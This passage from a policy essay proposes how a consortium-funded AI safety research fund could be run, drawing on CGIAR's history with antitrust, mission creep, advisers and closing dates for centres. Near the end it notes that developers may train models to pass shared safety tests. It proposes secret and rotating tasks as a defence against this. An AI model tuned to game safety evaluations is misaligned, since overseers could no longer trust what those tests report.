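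Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety discussions. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The consortium should therefore assume that it won't get a waiver.

The safest approach is for a government or foundation to run the fund and for each company to sign its own agreement with the fund. The fund would publish its results for everyone and leave each company to decide how to respond. Companies should not discuss product plans at the fund's meetings, and a lawyer should attend to stop them if they do.

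The companies should also avoid making their gifts conditional on rivals giving the same amount. Such conditions are a common way to stop free riding, but between competitors they could look like another private agreement. The foundation could offer to match each company's gift instead. These precautions are speculative, since the suit concerns a different kind of cooperation, but they would be easy to take.

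### How can the fund keep its mission narrow?

A written mission helps but is not enough. CGIAR's 1977 mission was narrow, and its members widened it whenever they wanted to add something. An AI fund might adopt this mission: "To produce and publish methods and tests that make advanced AI systems safer, and that no single developer has enough reason to pay for." Managers could then reject a project that would only make one company's chatbot more reliable, or a study of AI's effect on wages.

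The fund should also require any donor who wants to add a subject to show that its money is new or name the existing work that the fund should cut. CGIAR's donors did neither when they added forestry.

AI changes quickly, so a narrow mission could exclude the next serious danger. The fund could leave 10 percent of its budget, or $30 million, open to any work on AI safety, and review the mission every three years. Two thirds of its members would have to approve any change to the mission.

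Ten science advisers could each control $3 million of this $30 million. A researcher with an unusual idea would then need to persuade only one of them, rather than a panel. An adviser could also approve a small grant within weeks. To keep the consortium from funding something dangerous, any two other advisers could block a grant.

The advisers would propose how to divide the rest of the pool among programmes, and their proposal would take effect unless two thirds of the funders voted to change it. CGIAR's Council, by contrast, approves the allocation of untied money after considering its advisers' views, so it can ignore their advice without having to vote it down. CGIAR's early advisers had more influence because the World Bank followed their priorities when allocating its money.

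Advisers may favour their friends and their own theories, especially in a small field. They should serve for three years, disclose their interests, and take no part in decisions about their own institutions. The fund should also publish their choices and later ask outsiders to judge the results. Advisers will still make mistakes, but they have less reason than a donor to keep a popular subject going after it has stopped producing anything.

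### Should projects end unless funders renew them?

At CGIAR, closing a centre required nearly everyone's agreement. If an AI safety consortium gave each centre a closing date, the centre's supporters would instead have to win a vote to keep it open. A simple majority should be enough for renewal, because requiring consensus would let one hostile donor close a good centre.

In most cases the fund can avoid founding centres. It can give grants of three or four years to universities and nonprofits, which already have buildings and staff, and no treaty would prevent the grants from ending. If it needs a centre, perhaps to hold sensitive test results, it could set one up for five years and decide in the fourth whether to renew it.

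Senior researchers may not want to move for a job that could disappear. CGIAR's own framework warns that sudden cuts make it harder to attract and keep the best scientists. An announced closing date is less disruptive, and a centre can save for it. For example, a centre that spends $20 million a year, including $12 million on salaries, could set aside $2.4 million a year and after five years have enough to pay everyone for another year. This is expensive, at 12 percent of the centre's budget, so the fund should accept it only for people it could not otherwise recruit.

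Closing dates can also encourage researchers to choose work that will look impressive before the vote. Reviewers could judge a long project by whether it has answered the questions it planned to answer by that date, rather than by whether it has finished. CGIAR's experience shows why the fund needs a way to close centres, but it doesn't show whether this method would work.

Fixed terms may also make groups compete harder for the next grant. In *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research*, Fowler and Coffey argue that the centres' failure to cooperate is "cultural, not structural". They want promotion committees to ask for reviews from other centres and more staff to spend time at one another's institutes. But they also recommend funding joint teams, and say that reorganisation will fail if incentives reward competition. So even on their account, funding rules seem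 to be part of the solution.

Shared tests and computing would give groups a practical reason to cooperate. With $60 million a year, the fund could rent computers and offer time on them to any group that agreed to run the shared tests and publish its results. This would make different groups' findings easier to compare, and a group that refused would lose computing time it needed. CGIAR's genebanks are the closest precedent, because breeders everywhere use the same collections even when their centres compete for money.

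If everyone uses the same test, everyone may miss the same danger, and developers may train their models to pass the test. The fund should keep some tasks secret, replace old ones regularly, and pay a few groups to look for flaws in the tests. This would probably be worth $9 million a year, a tenth of the testing budget, even if most of those groups found nothing.
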